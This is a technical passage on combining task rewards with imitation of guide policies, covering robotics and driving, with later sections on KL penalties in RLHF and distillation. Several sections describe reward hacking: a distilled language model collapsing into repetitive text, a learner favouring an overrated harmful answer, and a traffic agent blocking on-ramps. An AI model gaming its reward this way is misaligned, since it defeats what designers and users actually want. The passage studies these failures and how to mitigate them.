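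Shenfeld and colleagues used λ₀ = 3 and started with m = 9, so λ began at 0.3. Like PIES, TGRL learns separate values for the task reward and the imitation term. Each learner collected half the experience and trained on all of it.

The constraint can prevent the imitation term from pulling the agent away from optimal task performance. If the unguided learner eventually finds an optimal policy, only policies with the optimal task return satisfy the constraint, so the imitation term affects only which of them the agent learns. If the unguided learner stops at a poor policy, this protection is correspondingly weak.

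The hardest test was a simulated robot hand that had to turn a pen to a target orientation using touch sensors and its own joint positions. The guide also had the pen's position and velocity, so it never needed to run its fingers along the pen to locate it. An attempt succeeded if the pen came within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of the target. The researchers averaged the results across 1,000 random starting positions and targets.

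| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Guide | 78% |
| Learner with the task reward only | 47% |
| Learner with imitation only | 54% |
| Learner with TGRL | 73% |

The unguided learner's 47% reflects a failure of learning, since its objective was the task itself and TGRL shows that a policy with the same sensors can do much better. The imitation learner's objective, by contrast, did not reward feeling for the pen, so more training would probably not have closed the gap.

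On the same task, TGRL also ended up performing better than agents trained with any of the fixed weights that Shenfeld and colleagues tried. Its weight started high and fell as the learner improved. This comparison doesn't show why the fixed weights did worse. A small fixed weight may have given the learner too little help, while a large one may have made a different policy optimal. Training each run further with the weight set to zero would have helped to separate these explanations.

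The researchers compared TGRL with three other ways of combining a guide and a task reward, on four tasks including Tiger Door. In another task, Memory, the learner had to visit a room to see which of two objects was its target. In Light-Dark Ant, a four-legged robot could measure its position accurately only by making a detour through a lit area.

COSIL, one of the alternatives, adjusts λ to keep the learner at a fixed distance from the guide. With the best of eight distances for each task, it matched TGRL on three of the four tasks, but its average performance across all eight distances was much lower. The right distance depends on how far the learner's best policy is from the guide, which the designer usually doesn't know.

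ADVISOR uses a different weight in each state. It first trains a policy purely to imitate, then compares that policy with the guide. Where the two disagree, it gives more weight to the task reward, on the assumption that the learner lacks information. This worked in Light-Dark Ant and Lava Crossing, but did no better than pure imitation in Tiger Door and Memory. In Tiger Door, the imitating policy can match the guide perfectly until the corridor splits. ADVISOR therefore makes the learner follow the guide past the button, and gives the task reward more weight only when it is too late. Longer training would not correct this, because the flaw is in the objective.

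The last alternative was potential-based shaping, with the value function of an imitating policy as the potential. It learned more slowly than the other guided methods and did not consistently do well. Since this shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, the problem must be in learning that policy. One likely reason in Tiger Door is that the imitating policy seldom touches the button, so its value function barely indicates that touching it is useful.

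TGRL was the only method that did well on all four tasks, and it used the same settings throughout. Shenfeld and colleagues re-implemented the competing methods themselves and adapted two of them to a different type of learning algorithm, so the original versions might have performed differently. When the guide had no such flaw, TGRL reached the guide's performance slightly later than pure imitation did. This happened on three simulated walking and running tasks where the learner could work out the missing velocities from past positions.

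### When the unguided learner learns nothing

Shenfeld and colleagues also weakened their privileged guides, so that some reached the goal in only 80% or 40% of episodes. They did this in Tiger Door and in Lava Crossing, where the learner has to cross a grid without stepping on lava. The guide there has the whole map, but the learner sees only a 5-by-5 patch of squares. The table gives the learners' success rates after training converged, averaged over ten runs.

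| Guide's success rate | Learner in Tiger Door | Learner in Lava Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 100% | 97% |
| 40% | 100% | 65% |

In Tiger Door, the weakest guide was as useful as the best one. In Lava Crossing, the learner did better than the 40% guide but still failed in about a third of episodes, while an unguided learner had a success rate of 0%.

TGRL's rule for setting λ is least informative in this situation. If the unguided learner never succeeds, any guided learner that sometimes succeeds satisfies the constraint, however far it falls short of the best policy. The program keeps lowering m, and λ rises towards λ₀. The guided learner's imitation term then has a large, nearly constant weight, which may make some of the guide's mistakes optimal. Training on shared experience reduces this risk, because the unguided learner can learn from the guided learner's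 successes. In Light-Dark Ant, TGRL did worse when each learner trained only on its own experience.

Slow learning is another possible explanation for the 65%. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that a learner may have to pass through policies worse than the guide before it reaches a better one, so it can get stuck near the guide's policy even if the shaped reward favours the better one. The published results do not show which explanation applies in Lava Crossing.

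A weak guide did less harm in the robot hand task when the guide and the learner both observed everything. The learner quickly reached the guide's level, kept improving, and eventually performed about as well as a learner trained on task reward alone. That unguided learner did well, so the constraint was hard to satisfy.

### Newer work on privileged guides

Li and colleagues object to methods that rely on the task reward once imitation stops helping, because these can waste a guide that took substantial resources to train. Their alternative, Guided Policy Optimization, trains the guide and the learner together. The guide collects experience and uses its extra information to improve at the task, and then the learner trains to copy the guide. Before the next round, the program resets the guide to the learner's policy, so the guide's behavior never moves far beyond what the learner can imitate.

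The second two-door problem shows why this can work. At the start, both policies open each door half the time. The guide gains 2 by choosing the left door when it is correct, but only 1 by choosing the right door when that is correct, so its update towards the left door is twice as strong. The learner cannot tell the two situations apart, so it copies the average of the two updates and becomes slightly more likely to open the left door. After many such updates, it opens the left door every time, which is its best policy.

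Li and colleagues prove that if the reset is exact, the learner's updates are the same as those of a standard reinforcement learning method using the learner's own observations. The objective is therefore the task return, and it does not favour a policy the learner cannot carry out. Their practical versions do not reset the guide exactly. One penalises the guide for its KL divergence from the learner and adjusts the penalty's weight during training. They report that their approach significantly outperformed existing methods on control tasks with noisy observations and on tasks that require memory.

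Privileged guides do not always cause problems. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compared pure imitation of a privileged guide with ordinary reinforcement learning on three simulated walking and running tasks. The guides had the full state, while the learners had to act from a short history of images. Imitation became less competitive as the researchers added more noise to the robots' motors.

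Their theory suggests why. If the robot moves predictably, a learner can work out the true state from past observations and then act as the guide would, but random movement leaves it uncertain about the state. Let ε be the learner's average uncertainty at a step, defined as 1 minus the probability of the most likely state. Suppose total reward is at most 1, ε is the same at every step, and the learner guesses a state according to the probabilities it assigns, then takes the guide's action for that state. Over H steps, it earns at most 2Hε less reward than the guide. With 100 steps and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.2, but with ε = 0.01 the bound is 2, which is too large to be informative.

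Song and colleagues also found that a guide trained with extra motor noise could be better to copy than one trained for the actual task, because its actions were easier to predict from images. The guide with the highest return is therefore not necessarily the best one for a learner. These experiments had no combined reward, so they show how useful a privileged guide's actions are, but not how much weight to give them.

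Robotics researchers still have to account for this problem in their designs. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) notes that situations that look identical to the learner can require different actions from the guide. Its system gives the learner a memory of past observations and a course of action predicted from the initial scene, so that fewer situations look the same.

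### An overconfident guide

A guide cloned from demonstrations may be accurate where it has data and wrong elsewhere. Its errors would do little harm if its probabilities reflected how reliable its actions were, but Rudner and colleagues found that cloned guides are often most confident where they have the least data. The variance σ² of their cloned networks collapsed towards zero away from the demonstrations.

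Training fits the network to the demonstrated actions but does not constrain its actions in other states. Wu and colleagues added a bonus for randomness to the cloning loss, which only partly corrected this. The variance was still higher near the demonstrations than away from them, except in a few isolated patches.

The variance matters because it sets the strength of the pull towards the guide. With a Gaussian guide of mean μ, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the learner's action a is

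−(a − μ)/σ².

If the learner's action differs from the guide's by 0.3, the size of this slope is 30 at σ² = 0.01 and 300 at σ² = 0.001. With λ fixed, updates can therefore become so large as the variance shrinks toward zero that the task reward has almost no effect on them.

A small variance also moves the optimum. In the earlier one-step task, the task reward is −(a − 1)² and the guide chooses 0. If the guide's log-likelihood has a weight of λ = 0.01 and its variance is σ², the best action is 1/(1 + λ/(2σ²)), which is 0.67 at σ² = 0.01 and 0.17 at σ² = 0.001. A small variance can therefore worsen the optimum and make training unstable at the same time, so researchers have to separate the two effects in experiments.

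Rudner and colleagues first changed only the guide's variance. On simulated walking and running tasks, they gave every guide the same mean actions, which achieved 60% of the best known performance, and set the variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in all states. Lower variances made the penalty and the gradients much larger, and returns either collapsed or rose less. Variances below 0.001 caused numerical overflow.

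This confirms that the size of the variance matters, but making it ten times smaller everywhere has nearly the same effect as multiplying λ by ten. A learner that levelled off near 60% might have reached an optimum close to the guide, and only returns well below 60% would clearly indicate a training failure. The test also used a constant variance, so it did not measure the harm from a guide that is confident in the wrong places.

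The more informative test used a simulated five-fingered hand that had to unlatch and open a door, with a reward only for success. The demonstrations were 25 successful attempts. Again, all guides had the same mean actions, which opened the door about 80% of the time, but this time their variances came from different models. Some were neural networks, including *ensembles*, which combine several networks and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty. Another was a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts by comparing a new state with the recorded ones. Its variance is small near the recorded states and grows with distance from them.

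Learners reached success rates of at most 20% and later got worse when the variances came from neural networks, but the success rate was nearly 100% when the variance came from the Gaussian process.

A learner that copied any of these guides would have incurred no KL penalty and opened the door about 80% of the time, assuming that the guide's own small random variations did not spoil its movements. By the inequality at the start of this section, the optimum under the shaped reward should therefore have been at least roughly that good. A success rate of 20% or less means that training failed to find that optimum. The learner that succeeded nearly 100% of the time improved on the guide's actions, so the KL penalty did not confine it to them.

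All the neural-network variances in these experiments had a minimum of about 0.01, which limits the size of the gradients but does not solve the problem. The minimum stops the variance from vanishing, but it does not make the variance larger where the guide is unreliable. In an unfamiliar state, the guide may choose a bad action, and the learner must be able to depart from it. When the variance is at its minimum, the penalty for a given departure is the same whether the guide is right or wrong. Lowering λ would reduce this penalty, but it would also do so near the demonstrations, where the guide is useful.

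Replacing the Gaussian with a Laplace distribution, which penalises large departures less severely, did not solve the problem either. Its slope grows as 1/σ instead of 1/σ², but its width σ also collapsed away from the data. Learners with a Laplace guide learned nothing useful on the door task or a pen-turning task.

Neural-network variances do not always ruin training. On a simulated running task with 15 demonstrations, learners with guides based on ensembles were competitive with the learner that used a Gaussian process. The gap grew when Rudner and colleagues used only one demonstration, because the Gaussian process did as well with one as with 15. But training was slower with the Gaussian process, taking 47 seconds per round with all 15 demonstrations, compared with 12 seconds for a single neural network.

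## Robots and controllers trained with a guide

Robotics engineers usually report how often a trained policy succeeds and how much training it took. They seldom test whether the imitation term changed which policy is optimal. A high success rate shows that the learner hasn't simply copied its guide's failures. But policies that succeed equally often can still differ in speed, route or caution, and an imitation term can change any of these.

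### A moving target for the robot's hand

*Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, from the robotics company Sanctuary AI, presents a method called TIGER. In most of its tasks, the robot earns a task reward only when it succeeds, for example by lifting a block. The guide is a policy cloned from demonstrations. Every 10 steps, the guide predicts its next 20 actions, and a program converts them into a path for the robot's hand. The point 10 steps ahead on this path becomes the learner's target and is included in its observations.

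The program scores the hand's alignment with the target by

m = exp(−5d)·exp(−10θ),

where d is the distance in metres and θ the difference in orientation in radians. A perfect match scores 1. A target 6 cm away and turned by 0.03 radians (under 2 degrees) scores 0.55. Scores of this form are common in motion tracking, and TIGER's design draws on DeepMimic, a 2018 system that trained simulated characters to reproduce example motions.

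TIGER's imitation term is the change in m from one step to the next. A learner that moves from a score of 0.55 to a perfect match earns 0.45 in total, however many steps it takes. It then earns nothing more for staying at the target and loses reward if it moves away. This design is meant to discourage stalling.

### What the weighting rule prevents

The original formula weights the imitation reward and the task reward separately. Dividing both weights by the task reward's weight gives λ = 0.1 on the real robot and between 0.05 and 0.2 in simulation, with success worth 1. The designers chose the weights so that the most a failed attempt can earn from imitation is less than the reward for success. They aimed for a ratio of about 1 to 1.5 between these two amounts, which limits a failed attempt to about 0.67.

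Picking up a block takes at most 100 steps, so the learner gets up to 10 targets. If each target starts at a score of 0.55 and the learner reaches all of them, it earns 0.1 × 10 × 0.45 = 0.45, which is within the limit. ToolHang, a simulated task of assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it, uses the same λ but can take 600 steps. With 60 targets, the average gain per target must stay below 0.11, which means moving less than 2.5 cm every 10 steps without turning. A λ that satisfies the rule in a short task may therefore be too large for a longer one.

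The rule also adds up rewards without discounting, although training uses γ = 0.99, so it does not guarantee that succeeding is worth more than failing. Suppose a failed attempt earns the full 0.67 evenly over 100 steps. Its discounted return is about 0.42, while a success at step 100 that earned nothing from imitation would be worth only 0.37. In practice, a successful attempt would usually earn some imitation reward too, so failing would rarely be the better choice.

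The rule does not stop a slow success from earning more reward than a fast one, even without discounting. Suppose the robot can finish in 40 steps by its own route, earning nothing from imitation, or in 80 steps by following the guide through eight targets like the one above. After discounting, the task reward is worth 0.68 on the fast route and 0.45 on the slow one. The slow route also earns about 0.25 in imitation reward, which raises its total to 0.70 and makes it optimal. These weights satisfy the rule, because a failed attempt that collected imitation reward at the same rate for 100 steps would earn 0.45. The same effect occurred in the corridor, where a small bonus made the guide's longer route optimal.

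In two simulated tasks, every ratio that kept a failed attempt's imitation reward at or below the success reward worked about equally well. Performance was only slightly worse when the imitation reward for a failed attempt could reach twice the success reward. This may be because following the guide usually brought the robot closer to success.

### Why the difference is not a true potential

While the target stays the same, TIGER's reward is close to potential-based shaping with Φ = m. The only difference is the missing factor γ, since

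m′ − m = (γm′ − m) + (1 − γ)m′.

The last term is a bonus for being aligned with the target. Its discounted total cannot exceed 1, so at λ = 0.1 it adds at most a tenth of the reward for success.

The change of target matters more. When a new target replaces one the hand has just reached, the score drops from 1 to, say, 0.55. True potential-based shaping would subtract that 0.45 from the learner's reward, as D-Shape does when its goal changes during an episode. TIGER calculates each difference using a single target, so it doesn't subtract the drop, and the learner can gain another 0.45 by reaching the new target. The total therefore grows with the number of targets, which is why a longer route can bring more reward.

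A learner could even gain reward by going in a loop. Suppose it reaches one target, ignores the next and returns to where it started. Its score falls from 0.55 to 0.30 on the way back, a loss of 0.25, so the round trip earns 0.20, or 0.02 after multiplying by λ. Following the guide to both targets would earn 0.09, so the loop isn't worthwhile as long as the guide keeps moving. Subtracting the drop at each change of target, and including γ, would remove both incentives.

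### TIGER's results

The researchers added TIGER to an existing method, Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning (IBRL). In IBRL, the cloned policy proposes actions and helps estimate their value, but it does not change the reward. The table gives average results over five runs in simulation.

| Task | Guide's success | IBRL | IBRL with TIGER | Thousands of steps to reach 50%: IBRL, with TIGER |
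|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 70% | 91% | 96% | 35, 20 |
| Square | 60% | 91% | 92% | 80, 50 |
| ToolHang | 50% | 0% | 79% | 470, 330 |
| Assembly | 70% | 96% | 96% | 25, 15 |
| Box Close | 38% | 94% | 94% | 25, 20 |
| Stick Pull | 25% | 72% | 90% | 35, 25 |
| Shape Sorting | 10% | 78% | 93% | 115, 50 |

In the ToolHang task, the guide performed the first 150 steps of each attempt until the learner reached 50% success. IBRL reached 50% but apparently could not then complete the whole task alone.

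Besides receiving the imitation reward, the learner saw the target, and in some tasks it was trained on the demonstrations beforehand. In the three tasks from Assembly to Stick Pull, the researchers left out this earlier training, and TIGER still learned faster. In another test, they used the reward and the visible target separately, and the reward helped more.

Methods that used the demonstrations differently did worse on the hardest tasks. ResFiT, which learns corrections to the cloned policy's actions, reached 25% on ToolHang and 38% on Shape Sorting. DSRL, which steers a fixed cloned policy by choosing its random input, scored 0% on both. With the same learning algorithm and demonstrations, TIGER's reward led to a score of 92% on Stick Pull, compared with 84% and 60% for two learned rewards that estimate progress from video.

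On a real robot arm, TIGER learned to pick up a block in about 8,000 steps and to open a drawer in about 7,000, while the other methods took roughly 12,000. In a harder task, the arm had to insert an object into a slot in a disk, which never moved during the 50 demonstrations. With a stationary disk, TIGER succeeded 100% of the time, the better of two IBRL runs 90%, and the cloned policy 60%. With a rotating disk, TIGER succeeded 90% of the time, the same IBRL run 77.5%, and the cloned policy 10%.

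The learner went beyond its guide's behaviour by tracking a moving slot, which no demonstration included. On the harder simulated tasks, it also finished faster than the cloned policy. But a learner can be faster than a slow guide and still be slower than the best policy for the task. The researchers could have checked for this by continuing training with λ at zero and measuring whether the attempts became shorter.

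The guides were also less misleading than their low success rates suggest. In Shape Sorting, most of the guide's failures came at the final insertion, so its earlier movements could still lead the hand to the right place. According to the paper, a systematically misleading guide could bias the reward, but none of its experiments used a guide designed to do so.

### Guides kept out of the reward

In Jiang and colleagues' rocket landing experiments, the guide flies only the first part of each episode. The program chooses the length of that part at random between zero and an upper limit. The limit shrinks by 1/1,500 of its initial value after each round of training in which the average success rate is at least 30%. Once the limit reaches zero, the learner flies every landing from the start.

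An earlier version of this jump-start method, which kept the upper limit fixed, improved at about the same rate at first but then stopped because too few of its training episodes started where real landings do. The final policy, trained with the shrinking limit, landed successfully in 97.4% of a million simulated attempts, compared with 8% for the guide. Hardware tests confirmed that an onboard computer could run the policy fast enough, but the policy did not fly a real rocket.

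Jiang and colleagues also trained a learner with a reward for tracking the guide's recorded trajectories. The learner performed poorly, and they attribute this to trajectories that did not suit other starting positions and winds. Rewarding the learner for staying on an unsuitable path could well make a failed landing optimal, but the experiment does not rule out that training failed instead.

A reward that leaves out the guide can still differ from the task. Here, near misses received most of the reward for a perfect touchdown. A touchdown with no error earned 3.5, one exactly at a limit earned 3.4, and one ten times over the limit earned 2.8. The learner therefore had little incentive to get just inside the limits, though its high success rate suggests that this did little harm.

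A guide can also influence training through the loss. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Behavior Prior Reinforcement Learning*, train a network on the learner's own past actions to propose several new ones in each state. The program selects the proposal with the highest estimated value and pulls the policy towards it. The critic learns only from the task reward. The guide is not an existing controller, so it improves along with the learner.

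### A planner that supplies the reward as well as the actions

*Accelerating Visual Policy Learning with Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner to train four-legged and humanoid robots to act from depth images. The planner tries thousands of variations on a sequence of actions in a simulator and combines them, giving more weight to those with a higher task reward. The policy first learns to copy the planner's actions. In each of 25 later rounds, the planner searches for better actions from states reached in training, and a supervised loss trains the policy to imitate them. The weight of this loss falls from 1 to 0.04.

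The learner is rewarded for matching the positions, speeds and joint angles in the planner's original recording, not for matching the planner's actions. The task reward is used only to produce that recording. In effect λ is infinite, because the learner's reward consists almost entirely of the imitation term. A learner that matched the recording perfectly would have no incentive to find a better way to do the task.

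This kind of reward depends on tracking the right quantities. When a humanoid had to push an 18 kg crate, a reward for matching the body's position and joint angles did not distinguish pushing the crate from standing still, so Liu and colleagues had to add the crate's progress to the reward. In another test, they removed the joint angles from the reward of a four-legged robot learning to trot without cloning first, and it learned to shuffle instead. Its diagonal pairs of feet, which should touch the ground together, had a correlation of 0.21, compared with 0.86 in the planner's recording.

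Continuing to use the planner after the initial cloning raised the return from about 11,000 to 16,000 for trotting with depth images as input. But this return measures how closely the robot tracks the recording, so a higher return doesn't necessarily mean the robot walks better. The evidence on the task itself comes from a real four-legged robot, which crawled under a beam, trotted and climbed over a box using its own camera and no planner. That robot's policy was in turn trained to imitate the separate policies for each skill.

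### When closeness to the guide is part of the task

Sometimes the designer wants the learner to resemble the guide. A self-driving car, for example, shares the road with people, who expect it to follow their conventions. In *self-play*, copies of one learner drive all the cars, so they can settle on conventions that work among themselves but not with human drivers. They might drive on the wrong side of the road, or pass each other closely enough to alarm a person.

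Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained a guide to imitate 30 minutes of human driving recorded by Waymo. Their learner received a reward of 1 for reaching its destination, and its loss included a penalty for differing from the guide. The penalty was the KL divergence averaged over the guide's actions, with a weight λ of about 0.06.

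In self-play, learners with and without the penalty both reached their destinations about 93% of the time. Their reward curves were also similar, although the learner without the penalty drifted further and further from human driving. When the other cars replayed recorded human trajectories in 10,000 new traffic scenes, the learner without the penalty collided 27% of the time and the learner with it 15%, a difference that the self-play success rates did not show.

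The penalty also passed some of the guide's mistakes on to the learner. Replaying the recorded actions took cars off the road more than 12% of the time, partly because the researchers had to infer those actions from noisy position data. The learner avoided most of these errors, but it left the road more often as λ increased, as would be expected with a guide-weighted penalty. Cornelisse and Vinitsky doubt whether a KL penalty can replace the parts of good driving that the reward leaves out.

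Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, repeated the approach with 20 billion steps of simulated driving instead of about 140 million. The reward was now 1 for arriving and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. Among replayed human traffic, the learner caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes without the penalty and 0.7% with it, using a guide cloned from 30 minutes of driving. It left the road more often with the penalty, in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%. The share of scenes completed without any collision or departure from the road was almost the same, 96.8% with the penalty and 96.7% without.

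The penalty also slowed the learner, which took 64 steps on average to reach its destination, compared with 38 without the penalty. This was an improvement here, though it might be unwanted in a factory robot. Discounting rewards a car for arriving as early as possible, whereas human drivers also keep their distance and give way. The penalty reduced the car's average error along the direction of travel, relative to the human driver's position at the same moment, from 13.3 to 5.6 metres. In terms of the three meanings of "goal", the imitation term moved the optimum away from the written task reward and closer to what the designers wanted.

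Designers can instead try to write these preferences into the reward. Cornelisse and colleagues point to GIGAFLOW, a driving system whose designers tuned nine separate reward terms. Using human data takes less work, but the data has to be good enough. With a guide cloned from only 10 minutes of driving, the learner completed 94.1% of scenes, fewer than with no guide. The simulator also took its roads, starting positions and destinations from human recordings, so the 30-minute figure counts only the driving the guide copied.

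A model that drives more like a human does not necessarily drive more safely. A model trained on 52 days of driving, mainly by imitation, scored higher on a standard measure of realism than the learner with the penalty (0.755 against 0.725), but it caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. All these tests used either recorded traffic, which cannot react to the learner, or simple simulated drivers. In 200 especially hard scenes, learners with the penalty caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time, sometimes because a recorded car cut in front of them too late for any driver to avoid a collision.

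## Language models held close to a reference model

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the set of probabilities the model gives to all possible next tokens. The guide is a second language model with its own probability for each token. The usual imitation term compares the two:

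c(s, a) = ln π_g(a|s) − ln π(a|s).

If the learner picks a token with probability 0.5 and the guide would pick it with probability 0.2, the term is ln(0.2/0.5), or −0.92. Its average over the learner's choices is −KL(π‖π_g). Its sum over a response is the log of the guide's probability for the whole text divided by the learner's. If the learner is twice as likely as the guide to choose each of ten tokens, it is 1,024 times as likely to write that text, and the terms sum to −6.9.

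### The starting model as guide

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people judge a language model's responses, and engineers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict these judgements. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The guide is the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the language model from just before this stage. The language model starts out identical to its guide, so the penalty for differing from it is zero at first and grows as the two diverge.

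*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the main purpose of this penalty as limiting the consequences of the reward model's errors. The penalty is not there to speed up training. A reward model is most reliable for text like the examples it learned from. The paper cites 2023 experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which performance on the true objective began to fall once the KL divergence from the starting model grew too large.

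The best policy under the penalty is the reference model reweighted by exp(reward/λ). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that maximising the shaped reward is equivalent to approximating this reweighted distribution. Engineers often adjust λ during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, so the objective can shift as the learner changes.

### A teacher's likelihood as the reward

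*On-policy distillation* uses the same imitation term to make the learner more like a better model, the teacher. The learner generates its own responses, and the teacher scores every token. The basic form has no task reward. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) analyse the method on competition mathematics and report that developers of frontier models have adopted it in large-scale training. They treat the teacher's part of the imitation term, ln π_g(a|s), as the reward.

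The table compares one pairing that worked with one that collapsed, using problems from the American AIME competitions of 2024 to 2026. In the pairing that worked, the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, which was made by applying reinforcement learning to the learner's starting model. In the pairing that collapsed, the teacher was Qwen3-4B, a larger, general-purpose model, and the learner was Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

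| Model | Correct answers | Responses cut off at the length limit | Severely repetitive responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL teacher | 39.3% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its learner before training | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its learner after training | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its learner before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its learner after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

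In the successful pairing, the learner nearly caught up with its teacher. But its advantage over the untrained model shrank as both made more attempts per problem, and disappeared at the largest number of attempts tested. Cui and colleagues looked for problems that only the trained learner could solve, but none remained after they drew another 768 responses per candidate problem from the untrained model and checked the solutions by hand. The result was the same with a second successful teacher. Training instead made correct answers more frequent. With the JustRL teacher, the success rate rose on 90.6% of the problems that the untrained model could already sometimes solve.

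In the collapsed pairing, the training loss fell as smoothly as in the successful one. Part of the problem was already present before training. When the researchers ranked the untrained learner's responses by the teacher's score, adjusted for the learner's own probabilities, the top tenth were mostly wrong and unusually long and repetitive, though the teacher almost never writes such text. The likely reason is that once a text has repeated a sentence several times, another repetition is easy to predict, so the teacher gives it a high probability. Each update also uses only the current token's score, as with an imitation term in the loss, so the update for the token that starts a loop doesn't account for the loop that follows.

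Cui and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the learner fitted the teacher's preferences increasingly well while its writing got worse. However, an exact copy of the teacher would have a KL divergence of zero and would rarely repeat itself. So if a model of the learner's size could copy the teacher, the collapsed learner had not reached the optimum of the full imitation objective. Its accuracy also rose slightly, so the collapse mainly affected length and repetition.

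Two changes reduced the problem without replacing the teacher. Leaving responses that reached the length limit out of the loss raised average accuracy across four competitions from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though only about a tenth of the sampled responses still contributed to training. A learner already trained on worked solutions reached 16.4% and never developed the loops, but it was also a stronger model from the start. All these experiments used small models and mathematical problems, so they don't show how common such collapses are elsewhere.

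### Adding a task reward to teacher matching

Yu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Based Self-Distillation*, add a task reward to this objective, so that the learner maximises

expected task reward − λ·KL(π‖π_g).

Here the guide is privileged: it is the same model as the learner, but with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution. Matching such a guide can do harm. Yu and colleagues cite analyses in which learners trained this way expressed less doubt, checked their work less and became overconfident. A guide that has seen the solution has little reason to check its steps, but the learner may need to check its own. Similarly, the guide in the Tiger Door maze never pressed the button because it already knew where the goal was.

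As in RLHF, the optimal policy is the guide's distribution reweighted by exp(reward/λ). The penalty in RLHF keeps the learner near its starting point, but here it moves the learner towards a better-informed version of itself.

The practical method departs from this objective because it never measures the task reward. For each prompt, the program samples one response from the teacher, y⁺, and one from the learner, y⁻, and assumes that the teacher's is better. It then computes the margin

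m = λ[ln(π(y⁺)/π_g(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π_g(y⁻))]

and trains the learner to reduce ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). This makes the teacher's response more likely and the learner's own response less likely.

If the learner becomes an exact copy of the teacher, every margin is zero and both responses come from the same distribution, so the updates cancel on average. Training can therefore settle on the teacher's policy, even though the stated objective has a better optimum whenever rewards differ among the teacher's responses. Yu and colleagues report the best average results among comparable methods on mathematics and tool use, with more stable training than earlier self-distillation. These results support the method but are weak evidence about the effect of adding a measured task reward.

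### When the stated reward is flawed

The earlier bound on lost task return assumes that the task reward is what the designer wants. If the reward is a flawed proxy, a policy that earns less of it may be better. This possibility is the strongest argument for deliberately letting an imitation term change the optimum.

In a made-up example, a reference model gives a good answer with probability 0.5, a useless one with probability 0.499, and a harmful one that the reward model overrates with probability 0.001. The proxy rewards are 1, 0 and 3, and the true values are 1, 0 and −10. The table shows the policy that maximizes the proxy reward under a KL penalty.

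| λ | Probability of the harmful answer | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.088 | 1.07 | −0.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.854 | 2.71 | −8.40 |

As λ falls, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the true value rises a little and then drops sharply. A designer who sees only the proxy would have no warning of the drop. At λ = 1, the penalty brings the optimum closer to what the designer wants, because the harmful answer is rare under the reference model and the good one is common. If the reference model gave the two answers equally often, the harmful answer would still be the most likely under a penalty of the same weight.

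### Conditions for an improvement

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, work out when such a penalty prevents reward hacking. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

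One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a learner trained on speed alone blocked the motorway's on-ramps with its cars, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation in ordinary driving gave no information about the effect of blocking ramps.

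The bound uses the *occupancy measure* μ, the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each pair of state and action. The difference between two policies is then the χ² (chi-squared) divergence,

χ² = Σ (μ − μ_g)²/μ_g,

which becomes very large if the learner often visits pairs that are rare under the reference policy. Measure each reward in units of its standard deviation under the reference policy. Then

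true improvement ≥ (1/r)·[proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

To prove the bound, let Z be the true reward and Z̃ the proxy, each shifted so that its average under the reference policy is zero. The part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for, Z̃ − rZ, has average zero and variance 1 − r² under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to another policy changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The average of Z̃ − rZ under the new policy is therefore at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

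Suppose r is 0.8, the proxy has improved by 2 standard deviations and χ² is 4. The true reward has then improved by at least (2 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8, or 1 standard deviation. If χ² were 25 for the same proxy improvement, the bound would be −1.25, so the true reward could have fallen.

Maximising the bound is equivalent to maximising the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). The bound is zero for the reference policy, so the policy that maximises it has a true return at least as high as the reference policy's. This holds only if the learner avoids every state-action pair that the reference policy never visits. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct tasks in which some policy beats the reference policy on both rewards but the bound can never exceed zero, so maximising the bound may miss available improvements.

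The designer also has to choose λ without knowing the correlation r, since measuring r would require the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds a robust-optimisation method on the same definition.

### Visited states instead of action probabilities

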